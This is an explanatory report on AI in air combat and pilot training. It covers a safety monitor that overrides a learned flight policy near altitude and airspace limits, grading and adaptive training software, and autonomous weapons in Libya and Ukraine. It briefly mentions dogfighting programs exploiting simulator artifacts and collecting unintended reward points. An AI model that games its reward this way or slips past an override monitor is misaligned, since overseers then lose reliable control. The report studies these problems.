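Developers still prefer to train in a simulator, because a program loses many aircraft while it is learning. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) adds that data from real aircraft are costly to gather and often classified. The paper also explains that the less the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons resemble real ones, the less of what the program has learned will work in flight.

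Pope and colleagues ran the same program with the same inputs on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The program ran 50 times a second, and the differences grew until some wins became losses. The team solved this by cutting off the last decimal places of the program's inputs and outputs. Since rounding errors can change who wins in a simulator, wind, worn engines and late sensor readings might cause trouble in real flight.

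One remedy is to vary the simulator during training. Developers can change the aircraft's weight, engine thrust or sensor errors from one fight to the next, so that the program can't rely on one set of values. Pope and colleagues planned to do this before moving to real aircraft.

### A monitor that can override the program

Engineers can't confirm that a large learned policy will never fly into the ground by reading it, but they can have a second, much simpler program supervise it in flight. Some F-16s already have such a system for human pilots. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. This doesn't require information about why the pilot, or the AI, got into trouble.

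Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a less abrupt version on the X-62A. Their monitor repeats three steps throughout the flight.

1. It calculates where the aircraft would go if it began a standard escape manoeuvre now. On the X-62A this was a level turn through 180 degrees.
2. It finds the smallest margin on that path between the aircraft and any limit, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of the permitted airspace.
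3. It mixes the pilot's command with the command for the escape manoeuvre. The smaller the margin, the greater the share of the escape manoeuvre.

The mixture is

command flown = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command,

with *λ* = *e*^(−*βm*), where *m* is the margin and *β* is a number that the engineers choose. Suppose they measure the margin in feet and set *β* to 0.01. At 500 feet the monitor contributes less than 1 per cent of the command, and the pilot would hardly notice. At 100 feet it contributes 37 per cent, and at zero it has full control. When the pilot turns away from the limit, the margin grows and control returns to the pilot.

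In September 2024 the team flew 14 tests in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The monitor kept the aircraft above its altitude floor and inside its airspace every time. However, the aircraft exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the monitor's model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept trying to fly below the altitude floor.

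These are good results, but a learned policy is a harder subject than a human pilot in one respect, because it might react to the monitor's interference in ways it never encountered in training. These tests did not cover that. The mathematical guarantee also holds only as far as the monitor's simplified model matches the aircraft, and that model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The monitor did not yet handle other aircraft, which it would need to do in a dogfight. A separate programme in April 2026 evaluated safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

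A monitor can enforce any rule that engineers can define in measurable terms, such as an altitude limit, a boundary or a ban on firing without a human command. But it can't check whether the aircraft ahead is an enemy bomber or an airliner unless something else has identified it correctly.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to use this kind of software on collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets built to fight alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs are the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The prototypes' designations start with Y, as in YFQ-42A. Kendall said the results of Air Combat Evolution contributed to his decision to go ahead with the aircraft.

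Each aircraft has two layers of software. Flight autonomy handles takeoff, holding a course and landing, while mission autonomy chooses tactics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) describes how mission autonomy turns a pilot's basic direction into complex action, such as finding a new route around a no-fly zone. The makers have published little about how much of the mission autonomy software they trained by reinforcement learning, so the AlphaDogfight results are at best a rough guide to its performance.

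The Air Force buys the layers separately. It owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which sets out how mission software connects to an aircraft, so any supplier's software should be able to run on any compliant jet. If a supplier's tactics turn out to be poor, the Air Force can replace the software without replacing the jet. In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reports that the Air Force had also integrated Shield AI's software with the YFQ-44A, though the two had not yet flown together.

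The programme's worst accident so far happened on 6 April 2026, when, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Investigators traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot belongs to the flight autonomy layer, which is separate from the "AI pilot" that chooses manoeuvres.

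In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, while the new one, which has to handle sharp turns at high speed, had flown about 43. The accident is therefore little evidence of whether AI tactics are safe, but it shows that they depend on the aircraft's other systems, because even an excellent dogfighting policy can't help an aircraft whose autopilot has its weight wrong. Flights resumed on 21 May after a software update.

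Less than a month later, the Air Force ordered both designs into production. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, and about 1,000 eventually. It also put six companies into a pool to supply mission software and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete over the first six months. By summer 2027, about a year after the production order, the service plans to choose a main supplier, whose tactics most of the aircraft will use. It will pay the full licence fee only if operators find the software useful.

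### What the operator decided in July 2026

In a test announced on 15 July 2026, a YFQ-44A became the first American aircraft of this kind to fire an air-to-air missile. It fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range, at a target that existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

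According to an Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off, and Anduril's software then received a target track, a record of where the target is and how it is moving. An operator then told the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired.

A human therefore decided that this aircraft should attack this target. The software then carried out the firing sequence, in a general's words, "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". That matches the events if "release" means the order to engage. Neither the Air Force nor Anduril described a second approval just before launch, or said how much freedom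 the software had to choose when to fire.

A human was therefore in the loop, and the aircraft acted as a semi-autonomous weapon system. But the operator did not have to identify the target, since everyone involved knew it was a simulated enemy. The test showed that an uncrewed jet could receive a person's order and carry out a launch, but it did not test whether the person could have recognised a wrong target.

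D'Urso reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026) that the YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target. Rogoway writes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) that the Air Force now wants at least 500 aircraft from this first phase of the programme by 2032.

### Other countries

Turkey and Australia fired missiles from such aircraft before the United States did, and they used physical targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma launched two Turkish-made missiles, one at a target drone. Later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. Trevithick mentions both firings but doesn't say how much of either attack the software handled, so they are evidence that the aircraft and missiles work together, but not necessarily that the software is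 good at tactics.

The Swedish company Saab announced in June 2025 that Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, had controlled Saab's crewed Gripen E fighter on test flights. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for combat beyond visual range and signalled when to fire, but the pilot controlled the trigger.

Chinese work is harder to judge from outside. Pope and colleagues cite several simulation studies by Chinese researchers, including one from 2021 in which a program learned team tactics through self-play. The methods are similar to the American ones, but a published simulation is weak evidence of what China's air force can fly.

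### When the pilot has only seconds

Saab's arrangement suggests letting software fly the aircraft while a person decides when to use weapons. Kendall doubted that this would work in combat. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to do what software does almost instantly.

The solution works well for some tasks. A program that dodges a missile uses no weapon, so a person has nothing to approve. Long-range missile attacks also leave a person some time to decide. Two aircraft that are 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour meet in two minutes. The launch has to come earlier than that, but an operator may still have a minute to look at the track and ask for a second sensor reading. Air-to-air combat is the main job the Air Force has in mind for its first collaborative aircraft, and with the AIM-120 much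 of it could happen at such distances, where Kendall's tenths of a second matter little.

A gun attack is much harder. The firing zone in the AlphaDogfight simulator was a cone 2,500 feet deep. Two aircraft meeting nose to nose at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,760 feet a second, so they cross the zone in 1.4 seconds. The cone is only about 105 feet wide at its far end, so a turning opponent may pass through it in a fraction of a second. A pilot may be able to press a button they were expecting to press in a few tenths of a second, but that isn't enough time to reconsider whether the other aircraft is hostile.

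If the pilot must approve each burst of fire, most chances to shoot will be gone before the approval arrives. Pilots would probably adapt by approving shots before they had properly looked. A right of veto is no better, because the pilot would have 1.4 seconds to notice the attack, doubt it and stop it, so human supervision would be mainly nominal.

The remaining option is earlier approval, in which the pilot selects the opposing aircraft and orders an attack forty seconds before the shot, and the software chooses when to fire. This still counts as a human in the loop, and it answers most of Kendall's objection. However, the approval is based only on what the pilot knew when giving the order. A friendly fighter may join the fight after that. If it passes close to the enemy and the software confuses the two tracks, the software will apply the order to the wrong aircraft.

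Engineers could make an approval expire after a set number of seconds, or cancel it whenever the sensors lose the target. Both conditions are measurable, so a safety monitor could enforce them. They would prevent some shots, and an air force that believes Kendall will want a long time limit.

The software that flies the aircraft also affects how much time the pilot gets to decide whether to fire. A policy rewarded for quick hits will tend to fly to positions where the chance to fire comes suddenly and lasts a second. Its developers could instead reward approaches that keep the opponent in view for longer before a shot, though the policy would then win somewhat fewer fights. They would make that choice when they wrote the reward, months before the flight, and the pilot might never hear about it.

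## Machine learning in the training of pilots

Pilots do part of their training in simulators, which record speed, height and control movements several times a second. Machine learning can use those recordings to grade a student's flying and choose what the student practises next. It can also control the opposing aircraft in simulated combat. An instructor still decides who passes, and no one fires a real weapon. The main danger is that students learn a bad habit in the simulator and repeat it in combat.

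### Turning a landing approach into a grade

Instructors traditionally grade from notes they take as the student flies. *Maneuver Identification Challenge* (2021), which describes a public competition using Air Force simulator data, calls this method labour-intensive and subjective. It proposes that software teach beginners the basics so that the few available instructors can focus on advanced flying.

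The Air Force Research Laboratory already had a simple grading formula, which Tashev, Winters and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Scoring*, tried to improve. For a landing approach it is

grade = [(1 − *v*) + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)] / 3,

where *v*, *h* and *p* are the student's typical errors in speed, height and path towards the runway, each divided by a fixed amount to put them on the same scale. A perfect approach earns 1. Suppose the fixed amounts are 20 knots, 200 feet and 2 degrees. Three invented approaches would then earn these grades:

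| Approach | Speed error | Height error | Path error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady landing | 4 knots | 30 feet | 0.3° | 0.83 |
| Novice's first attempt | 30 knots | 300 feet | 3° | −0.50 |
| Approach abandoned at low height | 16 knots | 260 feet | 1.8° | 0.00 |

The third student saw another aircraft roll onto the runway and correctly climbed away. The formula has no term for the other aircraft, so the climb counts as a large error in height. A student who ignored the obstruction and kept flying down the correct path would have scored 0.83.

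Smaller versions of this problem are probably more common. Pilots often fly slightly faster in gusty wind to keep a margin above the stall. If the steady student did this and the speed error rose to 10 knots, the grade would drop to 0.73. The laboratory's test flights varied in wind, thermals and visibility, so such cases could easily have come up.

Tashev and colleagues worked on a different fault. The software that receives the grades turns every negative one into zero, so a novice who improves from −0.5 to −0.1 appears to make no progress. They trained several programs on 1,290 sessions flown by 34 people, and the best one reduced the typical error in the grades from 0.51 to 0.11. However, they measured that error against "ideal" scores from a mathematical model of how people learn, and no instructor graded the flights for comparison. The program also used the same kinds of flying error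 as the formula, so it would probably grade the abandoned approach wrongly too.

A better remedy is for software to recognise which manoeuvre the student is attempting before grading it, so that it can judge the climb away from the runway as a climb. This usually requires labelled examples, which are scarce. *AI Enabled Maneuver Identification via the Maneuver ID Challenge* (Samuel, LaRosa and colleagues, 2022) describes thousands of Air Force simulator recordings with no labels to show which manoeuvres the pilot flew or how well. Programs could separate realistic flights from glitches, such as an aircraft that jumped across the map, with about 98 per cent accuracy. But the teams in the challenge had only one example of each manoeuvre to work from, and none had started on grading.

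A 2025 prototype needs far fewer labels. Haney, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Extracting Flight Maneuvers*, use an algorithm that searches a recording for patterns that repeat, such as a climbing turn. A small neural network converts each one into a list of numbers, and the software measures its distance *d* from a model example, which an instructor can supply. The score is

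*s* = *e*^(−*d*²/2*σ*²),

where *σ* controls how strict the grading is. A manoeuvre at distance *σ* from the model scores 0.61, and one twice as far away scores 0.14. The team reports that the search takes well under a minute for a ten-minute flight, which is fast enough for a debrief straight afterwards. But a score based on similarity also penalises a student who departs from the model for a good reason.

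### Agreement with instructors

Delisle, Lodi and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot performance assessment using a hybrid expert system and machine learning*, compared human and automatic grades for 4,454 simulated engine failures at take-off, which airline pilots flew between 2018 and 2020. Most of the team worked for CAE, a simulator manufacturer. Instructors and a program with hand-written rules graded each take-off from 1 to 4 and gave the same grade 70 per cent of the time. The instructor was more generous in 26 per cent of cases and stricter in 4 per cent.

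The instructors may have graded too leniently, or they may have seen good reasons for deviations that the rules penalised. It is impossible to tell which from the grades alone. Agreement between the software and the instructors rose from 63 per cent in late 2018 to 83 per cent in late 2020. Better rules would explain the rise, but so would instructors moving towards the software's standard, if they could see its grades.

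A machine-learning program trained on the instructors' grades matched them about 85 per cent of the time, though most pilots earned a 3, which made the grades easier to predict. In one set of 891 take-offs, instructors gave 638 a 3, so a program that gave every take-off a 3 would have been right 72 per cent of the time. On that set, one of the team's neural networks identified 22 of the 27 failures but only one of the 73 performances that instructors had graded as exceptional. When the team retrained it to give more weight to rare grades, it identified 24 failures but also failed about ten pilots whom instructors had passed, up from five.

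Companies already offer such tools to the Air Force. Shield AI, which supplies software for collaborative combat aircraft, advertises a platform that scores manoeuvres automatically, and says it first built the system for training on aircraft including the T-6 and F-16. The vendor's description provides little evidence about whether students fly better after using the platform.

### Adapting the syllabus

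In adaptive training, the next task depends on how well the student did the last one. Good instructors already do this. Software that automates it needs an estimate of the student's skill and a rule for choosing the next exercise.

In *Modelling the Training Process*, Tashev, Winters and colleagues (2022) modelled how a student's skill changes with training and checked the model against 22 people in a flight simulator. The version used for the grading study describes each student by initial skill, learning rate and rate of forgetting, and each exercise by its difficulty and the highest score anyone can reach. After every session, the software could update its estimates, then pick an exercise slightly beyond the student's current level or schedule a refresher before a skill fades.

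If the grades are wrong, the syllabus will be too. The student who abandoned the landing might receive three more sessions of basic approaches. After a few such experiences, students could learn to keep descending, much as a dogfighting program learns to collect points its designers never meant to offer.

A more cautious design leaves the choice of exercise to the instructor. FlightSmart, a tool from the simulator company FlightSafety and IBM, shows instructors an updated assessment of each student's strengths and weaknesses. It has passed acceptance tests for the Air Force's T-6A training devices, according to Flying's *FlightSafety Creates New Pilot Training Tool for the US Air Force*. Acceptance tests show that a product meets its specification, which doesn't establish that students learn faster with it.

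Other developers want software to do some of the teaching. *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (Guevarra, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained to imitate qualified instructors in straight and level flight. The program compares the student's actions with what it would do and turns the differences into feedback. *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models* (Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Lockheed Martin on a tutor that could explain mistakes in words. Such a tutor could be valuable to a student practising alone, though a language model can also give a fluent explanation that is wrong.

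### Opponents that learn

Simulated opponents that respond to the student are an old idea. Samuel and colleagues mention a NASA program from the 1970s that tracked an opposing aircraft and predicted its next move. Reinforcement learning can produce much stronger opponents, as the AlphaDogfight Trials showed. Two US companies, EpiSci and Red Six, have also used a simulated opponent in real flight, where a pilot over southern California fought a Chinese J-20 that appeared only on the pilot's visor.

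A program that wins every fight isn't necessarily a good training partner, since a beginner learns little from losing quickly. Self-play partly solves this problem, because developers can keep earlier, weaker versions of the program and let students work up through them.

A program trained in a simulator may teach students unrealistic tactics. A student who fought every day against a program that attacks head-on, as some programs did in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, might start to copy the tactic, or come to expect it from opponents who would never risk the collision. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* (2021) reports that Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed DARPA's air combat programme, warned that some learned solutions were "over-reliant on digital artifacts" of the simulator. Students can learn to exploit the same artefacts. The trials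 measured only who won, so they do not show whether such programs teach well. Testing that would require students to train against the program and then fight someone else.

### Pilot Training Next

In 2018 the US Air Force began Pilot Training Next, an experimental course in Austin, Texas, that aimed to cut basic military pilot training from 12 months to six (Lewis and Livingston, 2018, *Pilot Training Next*). Students had virtual-reality simulators in their apartments and could practise whenever they liked. Federal News Network reports that the course also recorded students' heart rates and where they looked, so that the Air Force could tailor its teaching.

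The first class had 15 officers and five enlisted trainees. Thirteen officers passed and two went back to the regular course, according to AVweb's *Air Force Tries VR Training*. The enlisted trainees also finished, but returned to their old jobs. Fourteen more students graduated in August 2019, and Air Force Times' *Virtual reality pilot training program graduates latest class, including Brits* (2019) lists the F-35 and the B-2 among the aircraft they would go on to fly. These classes were too small to show whether the course produced better or worse pilots than the regular course.

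Air Education and Training Command, which runs the Air Force's pilot training, quotes Heather Wilson, then secretary of the Air Force, on transfer, the extent to which simulator practice improves flying in a real aircraft. Wilson said that new trainees typically fly about 10 minutes of a 90-minute lesson while the instructor flies the rest, but that trainees with much more virtual-reality practice flew about 90 per cent of their first rides, or roughly 80 minutes.

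If that is right, the effect is large. But it measures how long the students held the controls, not how well they flew, and instructors who knew about the extra practice may have handed over control sooner. Machine learning may also have contributed very little. A student with a simulator at home gets many more hours of practice, and that alone could explain the improvement.

Researchers can measure transfer as the number of aircraft hours that each simulator hour saves:

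transfer = (aircraft hours without the simulator − aircraft hours with it) / simulator hours.

If one group needs 80 hours in the aircraft to reach a set standard, and another needs 60 after 40 hours in the simulator, the transfer is 0.5 (20 aircraft hours saved divided by 40 simulator hours). Wilson's figure can't be used in this equation because it doesn't measure how long either group took to reach the same standard. Testing the machine learning itself would require a third group with the same simulator hours and a fixed syllabus. The examiners shouldn't know which group each student came from, because a lower standard for one group could look like faster learning.

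Later evidence was also informal. In 2021, feedback from the units that received the graduates suggested the method worked best for students bound for the newest stealth aircraft. *The Air Force's Virtual Reality Fighter Training Is Working Best* (2021) reports that leaders weren't sure why. The Air Force then brought a revamped course to all three of its bases for novice pilots, with 220 simulators that students could easily use. It stopped putting simulators in students' homes, though these may well have been the most effective part of the experiment. Officials were confident that the new graduates were as good as earlier ones, according to AviationPros' *The Air Force Is Producing New Pilots Much Faster*.

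The U.S. Air Force has since changed the course again. Its newer scheme, Future Undergraduate Pilot Training, uses civilian flight schools. The service's *A major milestone achieved* describes a trial with the Italian Air Force that put students into an advanced jet trainer.

### The instructor's decision

Training involves no engagement for a human to approve, so the term "human in the loop" doesn't fit it well. The important question is whether a qualified person judges the student independently of the software. An Air Education and Training Command manual for crews of three light aircraft makes a flight examiner responsible for the grades and for a thorough debrief. If the student receives the lowest overall grade, a squadron supervisor must attend the debrief.

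An examiner has far more time to decide than an officer looking at a missile launcher on a screen. The examiner can replay the landing, ask why the student climbed away, and have the student fly it again. Even if the examiner wrongly fails a student, the mistake can usually be corrected.

A bad habit is harder to catch, because each grade may look reasonable. If the software rewards students for continuing poor approaches, an instructor who reviews good landings one at a time will see nothing wrong. Somebody also has to examine the grading rule and check whether students trained in the simulator make the same mistakes in flight.

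It helps if instructors form their own opinion before they see the software's, since people tend to rely on a machine's answer once they have seen it. In a study of a Boeing prototype, Boyer had instructors assess recordings independently before comparing their judgements with the software's. Boyer reports that the two aligned, but Boeing was assessing its own product.

### Training pilots to supervise automation

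Pilots who fly with autonomous software need the new skill of knowing when to leave it alone and when to take over. DARPA studied this as part of Air Combat Evolution, the programme behind the X-62A dogfights. Colonel Patrick Highland, who worked on the research, said the pilot would become a "fighter manager", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

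The test flights used two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. The War Zone reports that a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed, so that the pilot being studied felt as if the AI were flying. The pilot being studied had a separate battle-management task and could take control from the AI. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that cockpit sensors recorded this pilot's physical responses.

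Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report an experiment in which nine pilots each supervised an autonomous agent through dogfights in nine live-flight scenarios. The team measured three things:

- **Disengagement:** when the pilot switched the autonomy off. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* compares this to the miles a self-driving car covers before a person takes over.
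- **Cross-checking:** how much the pilot looked up to check on the autonomy instead of attending to the other task.
- **Mental workload:** how hard the pilot was working, estimated in real time.

No single measure of trust is enough, because a pilot who never looks outside may trust the software completely or may be too busy to look. Workload therefore matters too. The team also compared the readings with conventional subjective ratings of trust.

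The researchers mainly showed that they could track possible signs of trust during a real flight. They had not yet worked out whether a given pilot trusted the autonomy too much, too little or about the right amount. The sample of nine pilots was also small, and people may be more relaxed about an AI when a human is in the front seat.

Researchers need to know how good the software is to judge whether a pilot trusts it appropriately. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses three probabilities: the software's actual chance of success, the pilot's own chance of success, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. Suppose the software would win 60 per cent of fights from a certain position and the pilot would win 70 per cent. A pilot who believes the software would win 80 per cent trusts it too much, and will leave it in control when taking over would be better. If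 the software would win 80 per cent and the pilot estimates 50 per cent, the pilot trusts it too little.

Taylor's company tested displays to correct such mistakes, including one that estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots liked a simpler indicator of whether the aircraft was attacking or defending. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and an unreliable estimate could worsen the pilot's judgement.

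Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. The participants flew in real aircraft during combat manoeuvres, with the autonomy simulated. With the system on, they did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. Better performance and lower workload are clear benefits, but more trust is a benefit only if the software is reliable.

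Fighter pilots can notice bad automation when they are looking for it. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which 13 pilots monitored four simulated drones at a time and could tell the reliable ones from the unreliable ones. But four of the six scenarios contained a faulty drone, so the pilots had good reason to stay alert. A pilot whose software has worked on the last two hundred flights will probably watch it less closely. Instructors could counter this by inserting faults into simulator sessions without warning and grading whether the student takes over in time.

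## Weapons that attack without approval of each target, and the military case for them

In the July 2026 missile test, a person told a collaborative combat aircraft which target to attack. Many weapons in service need no such order. Ship-defence guns have fired at incoming missiles automatically since the 1970s, and few people object to them. Small drones that choose what or whom to hit are newer and much more controversial. The military case for both rests on the speed of combat, jamming, the number of weapons involved and competition with rivals. These pressures are real, but they mostly justify a narrower set of weapons than armed forces are now testing.

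### Eight weapons and one definition

The table classifies eight real cases as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a human has selected the target or target group.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon chooses | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships | The mode, and what counts as a threat | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | Yes, in automatic mode |
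| Patriot air-defence missiles | The mode, and whether to stop an engagement | Which object to shoot, and when | Yes, in automatic mode |
| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun | Where to put it, and possibly each shot | Whom to challenge, and possibly whom to shoot | Disputed |
| Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition | The search area and the time of launch | Which radar to hit | Yes |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone | Each target, or only the area | The flight path, or the target too | Possibly, depending on the mode |
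| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | The target | The final approach | No, semi-autonomous |
| Russian Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia | A particular petrol station | Which object there to hit | Depends on what "target" means |
| Ukrainian quadcopters in a 2024 test | The area | Every target | Yes, if the maker's account is right |

Phalanx and Patriot can fire with or without a person approving each target, depending on the mode the crew choose. Neither weapon needs machine learning to fire by itself. Phalanx compares what its radar detects with criteria that people set beforehand. Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena protect tanks from incoming rockets in a similar way.

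South Korea began developing the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2003 to take over some guard duty on its border with North Korea. The gun can detect people up to 4 km away by day and 2 km by night. It treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone as an enemy and prompts them for a spoken access code. If it doesn't detect the code, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a machine gun. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in 2008 that the gun could fire without a soldier's command, but a spokesman for its maker, Samsung Techwin, denied this in 2010. Outsiders can't settle the question by inspecting the gun, because the answer depends on its software and the unit's orders.

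Harpy circles an area for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects, according to *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal teaching case by Rešlová. The crew need not know of any particular radar when they launch it. The term "target group" helps to separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones only if it means particular targets that somebody already knows about. If it also covered "the radars in this valley", Harpy would be semi-autonomous, but so would a drone that a commander sends to attack "the soldiers in this valley", and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous.

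Harpy is clearly autonomous, but it worries people less than many newer drones because it targets powerful radars, which civilians don't carry. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher quoted in a news article that Rešlová reprints, contrasts targeting radars with using image recognition, which might mistake a child for a soldier.

The definition also has a gap. Suppose a program at headquarters selects a truck and assigns a drone to attack only that truck. The drone did not select the target and the program is not a weapon, so on a narrow reading no autonomous weapon was involved, although no person chose the target. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by counting software that selects targets and directs force as an autonomous weapon system in its own right.

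### What the UN panel reported from Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government began to drive back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating forces and supply convoys. The panel added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers around the world reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

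The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that explodes close to its target. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) explains that, unlike Harpy, it is designed to attack people, whom it recognises with machine learning. A person can also fly it manually.

The panel did not say that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone in Libya. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon hit the convoys. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers, in context, to the losses of Pantsir air-defence systems, though at least one news report took it to mean Haftar's soldiers. The government's forces were also using howitzers and rocket launchers, which makes it even harder to link a death to a particular weapon.

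The panel could hardly have established more than this. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that its members worked mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media posts. To find out whether a drone was acting alone, they would have needed equipment to intercept its radio signals. An eyewitness would not have helped much either, because Kallenborn says a Kargu-2 looks the same in both modes.

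According to EurAsian Times, the manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack. A Turkish official also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, though TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that this was technologically possible. Both men had an interest in denying it. Still, the evidence from Libya concerns what the Kargu-2 may be able to do, and nobody has shown that it attacked autonomously there.

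### Drones that finish the attack alone

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian troops call last-mile navigation, is software that flies a drone during the final part of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. It is mostly used on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes how one common system, the VGI-9, works.

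1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches with the help of an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen.
2. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed the jammer.
3. The pilot confirms the target and locks on to it.
4. The software flies the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

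The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a drone module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

These drones are semi-autonomous because a person selects the target. But once the link is gone, nobody can correct the software if it loses track. If a military truck passes behind a barn and a farmer's truck comes out on the other side, the drone may follow and attack the farmer's truck, which no human selected, even though the drone was not designed to choose targets.

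Other drones are harder to classify. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that their Bumblebee drones can pick out a specific target from a whole base, lock on and strike it, with or without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about drone autonomy, repeats this description. The Bumblebee is semi-autonomous if the pilot marks the target, but autonomous if the pilot only indicates the base. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can compare the ground with stored images to find their way when satellite signals fail. This makes only their navigation autonomous, so it does not make them autonomous weapons.

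On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose exactly what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall instead.

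Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers on board. The one in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it held pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack. The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot steered the drones by radio. It is less certain what the drones could choose for themselves, because the evidence for that depends on Ukrainian experts' interpretation of the code. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones but did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

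Kramer's sources call the drone fully autonomous, but the definition does not specify how large a "target" may be. A human selected the petrol station, so the weapon was semi-autonomous if the station was the target, and fully autonomous if the target was a tank on the forecourt, which the drone was to select. A drone that chooses among objects on one forecourt has much less freedom than a munition that searches twenty kilometres of road, though civilians can be expected on a forecourt.

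A test reportedly held near Bakhmut in 2024 is easier to classify, because the drones described would be autonomous by any definition. However, the account comes from a Ukrainian company that makes such drones. It says that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises the New Scientist report, calls the test a one-off.

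### Speed

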